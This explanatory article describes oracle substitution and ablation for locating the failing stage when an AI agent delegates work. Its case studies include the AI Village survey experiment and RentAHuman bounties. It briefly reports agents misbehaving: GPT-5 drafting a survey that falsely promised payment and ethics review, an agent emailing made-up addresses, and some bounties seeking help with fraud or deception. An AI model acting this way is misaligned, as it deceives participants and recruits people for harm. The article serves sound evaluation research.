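# Finding which stage fails when an AI agent delegates work: oracle substitution and ablation

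## Outsourced work as a sequence of stages

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take actions such as browsing the web, sending messages, running code, or spending money. An agent can do a task itself, or it can delegate parts of the task to people or other models and combine their results. Delegation takes several skills, and an agent may lack some of them. Researchers look for the missing skills in two ways. In oracle substitution, they replace one part of the agent's work with a correct version and measure how much the overall result improves. In ablation, they remove a part or make it worse and measure how much the result declines. Developers want to find the missing skills so that they can repair their agents. Safety evaluators sometimes argue that a model is safe because it cannot carry out some dangerous task, so they need to know whether it could hire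 somebody who can.

### An experiment without its experimental condition

The AI Village is a public project that gives several models a computer each, internet access and a group chat, and sets them an open-ended goal. In 2025 it told six of them (GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. Their topic was how far people trust recommendations from an AI. According to the project's own account, *Research Robots*, the agents worked for 30 hours across two weeks and recruited 39 participants, but forgot to include the experimental condition, the treatment whose effect they wanted to measure. Tekofsky's review of the year for the project, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says they instead left out the control condition. Either way, all 39 participants were in a single group, so their answers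 could not show what raises or lowers that trust.

The agents' first plans were far too large. Opus 4.1 proposed 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants, and Sonnet 3.7 invented rooms and time slots for in-person sessions, although no agent had a body or a budget. The organisers stepped in because the design would have promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval that the agents could not provide. They suggested a design without those things and mentioned Twitter, email and human helpers as ways to recruit people, and the agents cut the plan down.

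Opus 4.1 wrote the questionnaire in Typeform, an online survey tool. GPT-5 separately wrote one that the organisers thought made more sense, but it falsely promised payment and ethics review, and GPT-5 never showed it to anybody. For a pilot, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini filled in the Typeform survey themselves. Opus 4.1 computed statistics on the three responses and concluded that the sample was biased, since every respondent was young and preferred not to state a gender. This check flagged the wrong problem. Sonnet 3.7 then recruited participants by emailing mostly made-up addresses and later posting on Twitter. Opus 4.1 analysed the data, and Gemini wrote a final report on the experiment's errors.

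AI Village places the failure at the point when the agents scaled back their plans, lost track of the goal, and merged the recruitment form with the experimental condition. This could be a planning error, if the reduced plan no longer had two groups, or a writing error, if the plan still had them and Opus 4.1 left them out of the form. Checking failed in either case, because three agents reviewed the form before launch and didn't catch the problem. Gemini could evidently find faults afterwards, so it is unclear whether the agents lacked the ability to check or used it too late.

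Any of these histories could have led to 39 participants and no usable comparison, but they call for different fixes. A sound plan from a human researcher might have been enough, or the agents might have lost it again when moving it into Typeform. A competent reviewer would have caught the gap before launch, wherever it arose, but the agents would still have had to fix it.

The Village cannot settle the matter. Tekofsky describes its events as existence proofs and warns against reading them as controlled measurements, because each model had one running copy with one accumulated memory, and the agents interfered with each other. The episode illustrates the diagnostic problem well, but it is a poor guide to what agents can do now, since the models are old and by the end of 2025 their successors already stayed on task much better.

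### The four stages and the worker

Suppose a client wants to know whether groceries cost more on the north side of a town than on the south side. The agent cannot walk into a shop, so it hires six people to collect prices. The agent still has four jobs to do, and these are the stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The client's task | A set of subtasks that together answer it | A necessary part is missing |
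| Instruction writing | One subtask | A brief the worker can follow | An ambiguity that the worker resolves the wrong way |
| Verification | The brief and the worker's result | A decision to accept, reject or ask for a correction | Accepting bad work, or rejecting good work |
| Integration | The accepted results | The finished answer | Correct parts, wrongly combined |

In decomposition, the agent picks twelve shops and ten goods and gives each worker two shops. If it picks all twelve shops on the north side, it repeats the Village's mistake on a smaller scale, and there will be no comparison even if every later stage goes perfectly.

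Instruction writing turns "two shops, ten goods" into instructions a stranger can carry out. If the brief asks only for the price of milk, one worker may report the price of half a litre of organic milk and another the loyalty-card price of two litres. A better brief specifies the size, asks for the ordinary shelf price, explains what to do when the shelf is empty and requests a photograph of the label.

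When the results arrive, one worker reports a loaf of bread at 11.90 where the photograph shows 1.19. Verification should catch this error, but it can also reject a high price that is correct, and the agent then pays for an unnecessary second visit. In the last stage, integration, the agent adds up the basket for each shop. One southern shop had no eggs that day, so its nine-item total looks cheap beside the ten-item totals, and the agent may reach the wrong conclusion even though every price is correct.

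The worker is the person or model that carries out the delegated subtask, in this example whoever visits the shops. Misreading a label is the worker's error, even though verification exists partly to catch it. The worker is not a stage, and experimenters hold the workers fixed so that they can attribute any change in the result to the agent. The agent's end-to-end success is the share of whole tasks that come out correct when it performs all four stages itself.

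Holding the workers fixed leaves the skill of choosing whom to hire out of the measurement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a broader framework from Google DeepMind, includes it. The framework defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what, together with a transfer of authority and responsibility, clear roles, and some means of establishing trust. It covers people delegating to AI, AI delegating to AI, and AI delegating to people. Assignment is a separate step in which workers bid, the delegator checks their credentials, and a contract sets the monitoring and penalties in advance.

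Their framework also ties the first stage to the third. Under Tomašev and colleagues' "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a piece of work only if somebody can check the result precisely. Otherwise, the agent must split the piece again. For example, it could delegate "photograph these ten labels" but not "find out whether this shop is expensive". This is a proposal for how agents should delegate, not evidence of how well they do it, but it points to a difficulty in scoring the stages separately. An agent may verify badly because its own plan left it nothing it could check.

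### Oracles, ablations and claims of inability

An oracle is a source of correct output for one stage, such as a reference answer, a program or an expert. For verification in the price survey, it could be someone who visited all twelve shops that morning and has the true price list. For decomposition, it could be a market researcher who supplies a finished plan. An oracle needs to know only its own stage. When the AI Village's organisers intervened, they said what the design should drop but left the agents to work out a correct one, so they were not quite an oracle.

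In an ablation, the experimenter instead removes, weakens or corrupts a stage, for instance by having the agent pay for whatever price lists come back and use them without reading them. If the final answers are as good as before, checking added little on that task. The agent may still be excellent at checking, since careful workers may have left it few errors to catch.

An inability claim is an argument that a system is safe because the model cannot do a specified dangerous task. To support one, an evaluator can give the model the task, a computer and some tools, and show that it fails. But this only tests what the model can do alone. A model working alone scores zero on the price survey because it cannot physically go and collect prices. With a budget and a hiring site, the same model might produce a good survey. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) make the same point in *Security Risks of AI Agents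 Hiring Humans*, where they propose replacing the question of what agents can do with "What can AI agents pay a human to do?"

Hired help, though, extends what an agent can do only if the agent is able to use it. Tekofsky reports that in a few trials a single agent pursuing a Village goal typically did about as well as the whole group. The other group members were also models, and they distracted one another, so the result is weak evidence about a lone agent that employs competent people, but it does show that extra help can add nothing. An evaluator therefore has to measure delegation directly rather than infer success or failure at it from solo performance. How far stage scores can support a claim that an agent is unable to do a task depends on how those scores combine.

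### Agents that already hire people

AI agents can already delegate work to strangers through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, where they can find and pay people for tasks in the physical world. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described it as probably a gimmick, and the early offers fit that view. One offered 100 dollars for holding up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and another offered 5 dollars for photographs of things an AI might find confusing. The site's home page advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

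Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 bounties (advertised paid tasks) that were publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels: 52 through API keys, which let a program post directly, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The median pay was 25 dollars per worker. A minority of the bounties were for help with fraud, deception or other misuse.

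The third of listings posted programmatically could overstate the share from autonomous agents, since a person can use an API key or post through a connected model. It could also understate that share, since a bot that drives an ordinary web browser looks like a human poster. Timing gives some evidence of automation: one account posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another account, named "Cursor Agent", posted seven pieces of software and design work, apparently from inside a code editor. This is about the closest the data come to showing an agent splitting up its own job and delegating the parts. The site's labels don't help identify agents, because they marked all 99 programmatic posts as coming from a human. The data also show little finished work, as requesters had filled almost none of the 12,049 places they advertised.

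The site describes its process as prompt, match, proof and payment. Prompt is writing the instructions, match is selecting the worker, and proof is verification. Decomposition and integration are missing because the customer divides up the work before posting it and combines the results after paying. An outsider who studies the marketplace therefore sees only the stages in between.

Even the middle of the sequence is only partly visible in the listings. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited a later snapshot, from 31 May, with 779 usable listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Nearly half (48.5%) required action in the physical world, 57.8% asked for written confirmation and 37.1% asked for a photograph. Requesters evidently think about checking when they write the brief, but the listings don't show whether anyone, human or machine, then looked at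 the photographs and judged them correctly.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, set up an agent called Luna to run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and manage its staff. It gave Luna, which is built on Anthropic's Claude models, 100,000 dollars, a corporate card and the instruction to make a profit. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

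Luna later lost track of an attendance policy it had written, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action for months. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. In July, running on a newer model, Luna logged a shop opening that was 91 minutes late as "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

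The failure in the attendance case may have been one of memory, although it looks like one of verification. Luna did not act when the worker's conduct fell short of a written standard, but once the rule was in front of it, it reached a judgement that its human reviewers accepted. The lost rota looks similar, since Luna could make the plan but could not keep hold of it. Memory belongs to what Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call the harness, the software around a model that manages its context, tools and retries. They argue that a result belongs to the whole configured system, since a change of interface can alter the outcome while the model stays the same. A stage score also belongs to the whole system. If Andon Labs had given Luna a staff calendar that it could not misplace, its score for managing people might have risen without any change to the model.

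## Replacing one stage with a perfect or human-supplied version

Oracle substitution estimates how often an agent would have succeeded if one of its stages had been perfect. The method is older than language-model agents and comes from computer vision, where researchers wanted to know which part of an image-recognition program was most worth improving.

### People inside a person detector

Parikh and Zitnick (2011), in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, studied a program that finds people in photographs by replacing some of its steps with human judgments. The program extracted simple visual features such as edges, then looked for body parts, judged whether the parts were arranged like a person, and removed duplicate detections. Parikh and Zitnick hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to do some of these steps. For part detection, they cut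 the photographs into small overlapping patches, shuffled them, and asked ten people to label each patch as a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, some other part of a person, or no person. The program then used these labels to carry out the remaining steps.

The researchers tried eight combinations of adjacent steps on two sets of photographs. On the harder set, the program alone reached an average precision of 0.46, where a perfect detector would score 1. Human part detection raised scores on that set the most, by up to 0.24, so part detection was the weakest stage. Letting people remove the duplicates, with the whole image in view, added up to 0.15. Human judgement of how the parts were arranged made no consistent difference.

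Parikh and Zitnick could not replace feature extraction by itself, because nobody can read the features out of a human brain and give them to a program. Likewise, an experimenter can replace a stage of an agent's work only if that stage produces something another party could have written down.

Parikh and Zitnick's *Human-Debugging of Machines* named the method of replacing a component with a person. The paper requires that the person receive the same information as the component. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra information rather than from doing the step better.

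It was hard to give people only the information the program had. In one experiment, people had to classify images from texture alone. They would have recognised the objects in a grey photograph, so the researchers turned the program's numbers into abstract patterns. People scored 34% when the patterns were coloured bars, 47% with coloured squares or a map of grey shades, and 50% with a heat map, although the numbers behind all four were the same. A human score therefore depends partly on how the experimenter presents the input. Matching the input is easier with text, because an agent and an expert can read the same words, but an expert on supermarkets still cannot set aside what they know about them.

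### The procedure

For an agent that delegates, the experiment runs as follows. Each version of it is an arm.

1. Choose the tasks, the workers and the budget, and keep them the same in every arm.
2. Define what each stage receives and what it hands over. In the price survey, decomposition receives the client's question and hands over a table of shops, goods and assignments.
3. Run the baseline, in which the agent does all four stages, and save every intermediate output.
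4. Replace one stage's output with the oracle's, in the same format, and tell the agent to rely on it.
5. Rerun everything downstream. After a new plan, the agent writes new briefs, the workers make new visits, and the agent checks and combines the new results.
6. Score the final answers and compare each task with the same task in the baseline.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for each of the other stages.

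Reusing saved outputs in step 5 takes less work than generating fresh ones, but it can hide the benefit of a substitution. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested this in a customer-service pipeline with no human workers, where each of the four modules was a call to a language model. They supplied correct output upstream of the router, the module that picks which tool to use next, then either let the router run again on the better input or kept its old choice. Rerunning the router lowered their index of failure severity by about 1.0 on average. The index averaged 1.9 when the agent's first action was right and 4.7 when it was wrong.

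Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, ran a careful recent version of the procedure on software repair. They gave a single coding agent, with no workers under it, five kinds of correct information, such as the place in the code that needed changing or a test that reproduced the fault. They wrote each piece as a helper agent would have returned it, told the main agent to trust it fully, and ran each condition three times. The reproducing test raised success the most, and the list of older tests that must keep passing raised it the least.

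With all five kinds of information supplied, success reached at least 97% in every pairing of model and benchmark. A condition like this is a useful check on the set-up, because if success had stopped at 60%, the remaining failures would have had some other cause, such as a faulty scorer.

An agent that receives a finished plan also has more steps and money left for everything else, so part of its gain may come from the extra budget. When Li and colleagues had one model find the information and another use it, they allowed 50 steps for the first job and 70 for the second, to match the 120 steps of an agent working alone.

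### A worked example

Suppose an agent gets decomposition right on 60% of tasks, instruction writing on 70%, verification on 80% and integration on 90%. Assume that the stages succeed or fail independently, the worker is flawless, and a task succeeds only if all four stages do. End-to-end success is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.302. A one-oracle arm replaces one stage with a perfect version, whose success rate is 1, so that stage's factor drops out of the product. In an all-but-one arm, the agent performs one stage and the others are perfect, so end-to-end success equals the agent's success rate on that stage.

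| Stage | One-oracle arm (this stage perfect) | Substitution gain | All-but-one arm (agent does only this stage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 0.504 | 0.202 | 0.6 |
| Instruction writing | 0.432 | 0.130 | 0.7 |
| Verification | 0.378 | 0.076 | 0.8 |
| Integration | 0.336 | 0.034 | 0.9 |

Perfecting a stage raises the success rate by much less than that stage's error rate. Verification fails on 40 of every 200 tasks, but perfect verification would make only about 15 of them succeed, because another stage also fails on the remaining 25.

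A developer who can fix only one stage can use the substitution gains to see how much each fix would help while the other stages stay as they are. The all-but-one arm is better for an evaluator who wants to know how good the agent is at verification, but it is harder to build because it needs three oracles at once.

Experimenters can also add oracles one after another. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) did this for agents' memory, first making retrieval perfect and then making the agent's stored notes perfect as well. It treats the result as pointing to a candidate stage, not as an exact division of blame. The caution is justified because a stage's measured gain can depend on the order of replacement. In the running example, perfect instruction writing adds 0.130 on its own but 0.216 if decomposition is already perfect. The Shapley value deals with this order dependence by averaging a stage's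 gain over all orders.

The example is simplified. In practice, good verification can catch a bad brief, and a hard task tends to make several stages fail at once.

### How many tasks, and what pairing adds

The true gain from perfect verification is 0.076, but an experimenter sees only a sample. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. With 200 tasks per arm, and different tasks in each arm, the standard error of the gain is

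√(0.302 × 0.698 / 200 + 0.378 × 0.622 / 200) ≈ 0.047.

The gain is therefore only 1.6 standard errors, and researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out luck. The experiment would need about 610 tasks per arm to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. The larger gain from perfect decomposition is 4.2 standard errors, so 200 tasks are more than enough to detect it.

Pairing lets the two arms share everything that the oracle leaves untouched. In the verification arm, the experimenter can reuse the baseline's plans, briefs and worker results, and rerun only integration. Out of 200 tasks, about 21 would go from failure to success. About 6 would go the other way, because integration happened to work the first time and not the second. If *b* and *c* are the shares of tasks that change in each direction, and *n* is the number of tasks, the standard error is

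√((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*) = √((0.106 + 0.030 − 0.006) / 200) ≈ 0.026.

The same gain is now 3.0 standard errors, and about 180 tasks would be enough.

Pairing helps in this example because both arms share the outputs of earlier stages. If the agent redid all four stages on the same 200 tasks, pairing would add nothing, since every task in the example is equally hard. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so matching them usually helps somewhat even when every stage is rerun. Pairing helps least for decomposition, because the arms have no earlier stage to share and the new plan sends workers out again. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, tested a simulated trading agent and could run both arms on identical market histories, but real shops may change their prices between two visits.

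Comparing matched pairs also shows where a difference arises. *Alpha* (2026) compared a scripted, always-correct planner with a language-model planner on 75 matched robot-manipulation trials. The scripted planner succeeded in 48 and the language model in 33. All 15 pairs with different outcomes came from the condition in which the experimenters had deliberately corrupted the planner's output, so the gap is not evidence of a general weakness in the model's planning.

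When a failed task succeeds on a second attempt, the success can look like an effect of the oracle even if rerunning the stage would have been enough. If an experimenter reran integration on only the tasks that failed in the baseline, about 6 of the original 200 would succeed without an oracle, because only integration had gone wrong in them. *ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for this with a placebo. It replays the agent's original action at the point of replacement, lets the agent continue afresh, and subtracts that result from the result with the replacement action.

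### Kinds of oracle

A reference answer is a stored solution, usually from a benchmark. For *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) built reference plans for 104 website tasks from steps that experts had marked as essential. A model turned the steps into readable plans, and the researchers corrected the ones that were incomplete, badly phrased or too specific. Stored answers are easy to reuse, and every agent gets the same ones.

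Often a task has several correct plans and only one is on file. For example, a price survey of ten shops may be as good as one of twelve. One correct plan is enough when the oracle only supplies a plan, but grading the agent's own plan against the file can mark a valid plan as wrong. For *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), annotators identified 54 valid plans that differed from the reference, and the grading model was instructed not to treat a difference alone as an error. With these instructions, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human annotators on 92.6% of the 54 plans. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) cites earlier findings that rule-based matching penalises valid alternatives, while model judges often overestimate success.

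The problem is worse for the later stages. To make instruction writing perfect while the agent still does its own decomposition, the oracle must write briefs for whatever plan the agent produced. Briefs written in advance for twelve shops are useless to an agent that chose ten others. An experiment that replaces only a later stage therefore generally needs an oracle that can respond to the agent's earlier output.

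A program can respond to any input and gives the same verdict every time, but it can check only what follows fixed rules. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) used a simulator as a perfect checker of routes through a grid. The simulator doesn't just accept or reject a route but also reports which step runs into a wall and why, so some of the gain may come from this extra information.

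Checking programs can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) audited a benchmark whose checker found the correct end state by running the reference solution in the agent's own environment and never undid the changes. Anyone who scored a run after the session ended was grading the reference solution's changes instead of the agent's. The audit's remedy is to plant defects in the checker and see whether the tests detect them.

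An expert can handle an unfamiliar plan or an odd brief, but experts also lose concentration. Parikh and Zitnick treated their gains as lower bounds because their online workers could be distracted and gave noisy answers. In delegation, the greater danger is that the expert silently repairs other stages. Suppose an expert writing briefs for the price survey notices that the plan contains no southern shops and adds some. Any improvement from this repair to decomposition would be wrongly credited to instruction writing. The expert should instead write good briefs for the bad plan, and showing them one subtask at a time, without the client's question, helps.

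The agent's later stages can hide a difference between plans in the same way. In *GRASP*, Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026) compared planning methods by running every plan through the same software. They switched off most of the software's error correction so that it could not make up for a poor plan.

Human experts and reference answers can give different gains for the same stage. In *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Scene Understanding*, Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues tried both in a program that labels everything in a photograph. Supplying the correct outlines of objects improved the labelling, but people who had to trace outlines along the program's own segment boundaries scored 80.2%, hardly better than the program's 78.8%. Real improvements to that component may therefore never match the gain from correct outlines, whereas any gain from a person working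 under the component's own limits is at least humanly achievable.

A stronger model is inexpensive and can respond to any input, but it makes mistakes. Yoon and Kim used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their oracle and took the agent and the judge from other companies, to reduce the risk that the judge would favour output like its own. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a model proposes a solution to a phone task and runs it from a clean start, and a human reviewer then approves it or sends it back. The model gets far more background material than the agent under test, which improves its answers but breaks Parikh and Zitnick's rule. Some of the gain may reflect information that the agent never had.

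### Oracles that leak the answer

A plan for the price survey should list the shops to visit. If it also includes the finding that prices are about 6% higher in the north, the agent can copy that figure and skip the rest of the work, and decomposition will appear to be the only stage that fails.

The graded answer can leak to an agent by accident. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, tested agents on reading the data sheets of electronic components. A late code review showed that their prompt had revealed the graded answer through two channels, so they closed both and reran all the experiments. A model that plays the oracle in conversation can also reveal too much. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) calls this "oracle leakage", which includes replies that reveal more than a perfect oracle would.

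To check whether their reproducing tests gave away the marking criteria, Li and colleagues replaced the test code with a plain-language summary of what the repair had to achieve. The tests' contribution fell by only 4%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from clearer requirements.

### Perfect output that the agent cannot use

In the person detector, people labelled arms and legs almost perfectly, but nobody had asked them to distinguish left from right. The program's model of how body parts are arranged needed that distinction, and it failed on some images despite the better labels.

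A later component can hide the benefit of perfecting an earlier stage, as happened in Alzahrani's trading agent, which contains no language model. When Alzahrani gave the agent perfect knowledge of whether the market was rising, stagnant or in crisis, its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, changed by 0.04 (±0.15). The next component, which used this knowledge to generate scenarios, reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between rising markets and crises. Bypassing that component recovered the lost performance. Alzahrani therefore records a null result as "unresolved" whenever a later component could be masking the benefit. Likewise, if a perfect plan doesn't help a delegating agent, the reason may be that the agent's briefs don't follow the plan.

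*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) treats this handoff as a source of failure separate from choosing a bad plan. A log of the agent's actions helps to distinguish the two. Ye and Lin found a model that gave correct values without opening the data sheet, and only the log of its tool calls revealed this. The same kind of log would show whether an agent had opened the plan it received.

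A good plan also does little to help a weak worker. Aghzal and colleagues gave their reference plans to a web agent built on GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, and it finished only 36.4% of the tasks. Clicking through a website is the worker's job here, so this figure reflects the worker more than any of the four stages. When the agent replanned after exploring the site, its new plans matched the human ones less closely, but it completed more of their steps.

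A correct component can even make the whole system slightly worse. In one of Mottaghi and colleagues' tests, replacing people's labels for image segments with the correct ones lowered object detection from 54.3 to 54.0. A less accurate component can also improve the system. People who saw only an isolated segment labelled 72.2% correctly, against about 77% for the program, which could also see the surroundings. Yet their labels raised the full system's accuracy from 77.2% to 82.3%. The program tended to repeat a mistake across neighbouring segments, while people's mistakes were more scattered and so easier for the rest of the system to correct. These results are a reason to check monotonicity, the assumption that perfecting a stage never lowers the success of the whole.

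An attempted repair can fail even at a stage with a large substitution gain. In Yoon and Kim's pipeline, supplying the router's correct output lowered the failure index by 2.0, the largest gain of any module. But when they added five worked corrections to the router's prompt, the index rose by 0.24. They suspect that the later modules had adapted to the router's usual errors, though their data do not establish this.

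### No full test with human workers

No preprint since mid-2025 appears to report an experiment in which an agent delegates to real people and researchers replace each of its four stages in turn. In the vision studies, people served as the oracle, Li and colleagues' coding agent had no workers, and every module in Yoon and Kim's pipeline was a model. Older crowdsourcing research may contain a similar experiment.

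Cost may be part of the reason. In the price survey, the verification and integration arms can reuse the baseline's worker results, but the baseline, the decomposition arm and the instruction arm each need new visits. With 200 tasks and six workers per task, those three arms require 3,600 paid jobs, which would cost $90,000 at the median rate of $25 that Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman.

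## Removing or corrupting a stage

An oracle shows how much a better stage would add, while an ablation shows how much the system depends on the current one. The two tests can give opposite results, as they do for these two invented agents running the price survey.

| Stage tested | Success without it | Success now | Success with it perfect | Loss from removal | Substitution gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
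| Instruction writing, by an agent whose briefs are faultless | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Verification, by an agent that accepts everything | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.35 |

Removing the briefs makes the success rate collapse because the workers no longer know what to collect, but the briefs are already faultless, so an expert couldn't improve them. Removing the useless checks changes nothing, although good checks would nearly double the success rate. A developer who ranked stages by ablation loss would therefore work on the briefs and gain nothing.

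The performance lost by removing a stage and the performance gained by replacing it with an oracle add up to the difference between having no stage and having a perfect one. Ablation measures only the loss, which is the part of that difference the agent already achieves.

Sometimes ablation can't rank the stages. In the earlier worked example, a task succeeds only if all four stages do. Deleting any one of them without replacing it reduces success from 0.302 to zero, so all four have the same ablation loss. Their substitution gains, however, range from 0.034 to 0.202. Deletion is informative only when the system can still get some tasks right without the stage.

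### Four kinds of damage

An experimenter who deletes a stage has to decide what happens without it. Verification is easy to delete because the agent can accept every price list without reading it. Deleting integration leaves no answer to score unless the experimenter substitutes a crude rule, such as averaging all the prices.

Replacing a stage's model with a weaker one keeps the stage running and tests how much skill the stage needs. If a small model writes the briefs and the success rate hardly changes, the task doesn't need a stronger model to write them, though it may still need briefs.

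An experimenter can also hide part of a stage's input. A checker who sees the price lists but not the photographs can still reject a loaf priced at 11.90 as implausible, but cannot find out that the label showed 1.19. The drop in success measures what the photographs contribute to checking.

Injecting a known fault leaves the stage in place but corrupts its output. For example, the experimenter changes one price from 1.19 to 11.90 and follows it through the system. Because the experimenter knows what the error is and where it entered, they can see any later correction.

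### Deleting one role at a time

Leave-one-out attribution deletes each component in turn from an otherwise complete system and records how far success falls. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared this deletion with model swaps in teams made up entirely of language models. Some teams had an orchestrator, a lead agent that split the task, gave each worker a subtask, decided when the evidence was sufficient and wrote the final answer, so one role covered nearly all four stages.

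On a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, deleting the orchestrator reduced performance by 0.23 in one team layout and 0.31 in another, while deleting a worker reduced it by 0.02 to 0.11. When the researchers kept the orchestrator but ran it on an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, the orchestrator usually ranked last or had a negative score. The team needed an orchestrator, but not the original model in that role. The replacement was not necessarily weaker than the original, so the swap is more a test of whether the original model was worth its price than of how much skill the role requires.

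MetaGPT shows the same contrast in a single role. The system, described in *MetaGPT* (2023), imitates a software company, with language models acting as Product Manager, Architect, Project Manager, Engineer and QA Engineer, who tests the code. *Agent That Matters*, an earlier version of Lu and colleagues' work, deleted these roles on two sets of short programming tasks. It identified the Product Manager, who turns the request into written requirements, as a "veto player", a game theory term for a member without whom the group achieves nothing. In the later version, Lu and colleagues instead replaced the model behind each role. The Product Manager scored −0.22, meaning that the system solved more tasks with a substitute model in that role. Replacing the models behind the Product Manager, Project Manager and Engineer together raised success from 62% to 79%.

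The veto may be weak evidence about the quality of the requirements. Each MetaGPT role works from documents that earlier roles produce, so deleting the first role may leave the others with nothing to start from. Lu and colleagues warn that deleting a role can make its contribution to the task hard to separate from its part in keeping the software running.

Deleting the QA Engineer, the role in MetaGPT closest to verification, made little difference or even helped. The tasks may have been so easy that there were few errors to catch, or the QA Engineer may have been bad at catching them. Deletion gives the same result in both cases. Replacing the QA Engineer with a perfect tester would distinguish them, because that would raise success only if there were errors left to find.

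Leave-one-out deletion is known to underestimate the importance of agents that can substitute for each other. One of Lu and colleagues' office teams had two agents with identical access to email and customer records. If either can cover for the other, deleting them one at a time can make both look dispensable, even if the team fails when both are removed. Methods that test every combination of agents, such as Shapley values, can detect this, but they cost more. On the Minecraft benchmark, leave-one-out deletion cost about $53, compared with $181 for testing every combination, and the two produced similarly useful rankings.

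Removing an agent can also raise the success rate. In the office teams with an orchestrator, removing the lowest-ranked agent raised it from 39% to 55% in one layout and from 36% to 51% in the other.

Asking a model to estimate the effect of a deletion takes even less compute, but it doesn't work well. Lu and colleagues gave language-model judges the agents' conversations and asked them to estimate how the team would have done without certain members. For the Minecraft teams with an orchestrator, every judge's estimates were less accurate than always guessing the average would have been.

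### When a rerun drifts

Suppose an agent runs the price survey in rounds, and the experimenter switches off verification from the start. In round one the agent accepts the price of 11.90 for the loaf. In round two it sends a worker to find out why bread is so expensive in that shop, and by round five it is running a different survey. The final result then reflects both the missing check and everything that happened to follow from accepting that price. Another run without verification might go wrong somewhere else, or not at all.

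Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, dealt with this problem in agents that write programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. Such an agent rewrites its program many times, planning each rewrite from the reports of a debugger, a code analyser and a profiler, which measures where the program spends its time. Removing one report and restarting the whole process changes the early programs, which in turn changes the later reports and programs.

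Their tool, CUDAnalyst, freezes the trajectory instead. It works as follows.

1. Run the agent and save the programs it has at each generation.
2. Take the saved programs from one generation and give the planner a chosen set of reports.
3. Let the agent make one plan and one rewrite, with the same prompts, settings and number of attempts each time.
4. Score the new programs at once, then go back to the same saved programs and repeat with a different set of reports.

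Every condition starts from identical programs, so differences between conditions can't come from the history. Writing an explicit plan helped when the planner had the reports and hurt when it had none. Removing only the planner would not have revealed this dependence.

Deleting a plan or a report also shortens the prompt, which could itself affect the model. Chong and colleagues therefore tried replacing the plan with a meaningless one of the same length. This hurt the weaker models but barely affected the stronger ones. They also shuffled the reports so that each program came with feedback on a different program, which hurt every model they tested.

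Freezing limits the experiment to measuring effects on the next step. A check that saves no task in that step but prevents a wasted round later would look worthless. The result also depends on which saved states the experimenter starts from, although Chong and colleagues found the same main pattern when other models had produced the starting programs. For a survey that passes through the four stages only once, the experimenter can capture most of the later effects by rerunning everything downstream, as in oracle substitution.

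### Why inject faults

Engineers injected faults into processors and memory long before anyone injected them into language models. As *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) addressed the problem of rare faults in systems that search a collection of documents before answering a question. Natural faults clustered in some components and hardly ever occurred in others, so the researchers injected their own, one component at a time, using only questions the system had handled without a fault.

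Some planted faults had no visible effect because the rest of the system compensated for them. The final test set of 480 runs favoured cases in which judges had confirmed a fault where one had been planted. The set is therefore good for testing fault-finding tools, but it gives a poor estimate of how often such systems compensate for a fault.

Injecting a fault also measures only how much that fault lowers success when it occurs. To decide what to repair, a developer needs to know how often it occurs naturally, which has to be measured in ordinary runs. A fault that lowers success by 80 percentage points but occurs in 1% of tasks reduces overall success by 0.8 points, while one that lowers success by 20 points but occurs in 30% of tasks reduces it by 6 points.

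### A wrong message at the start

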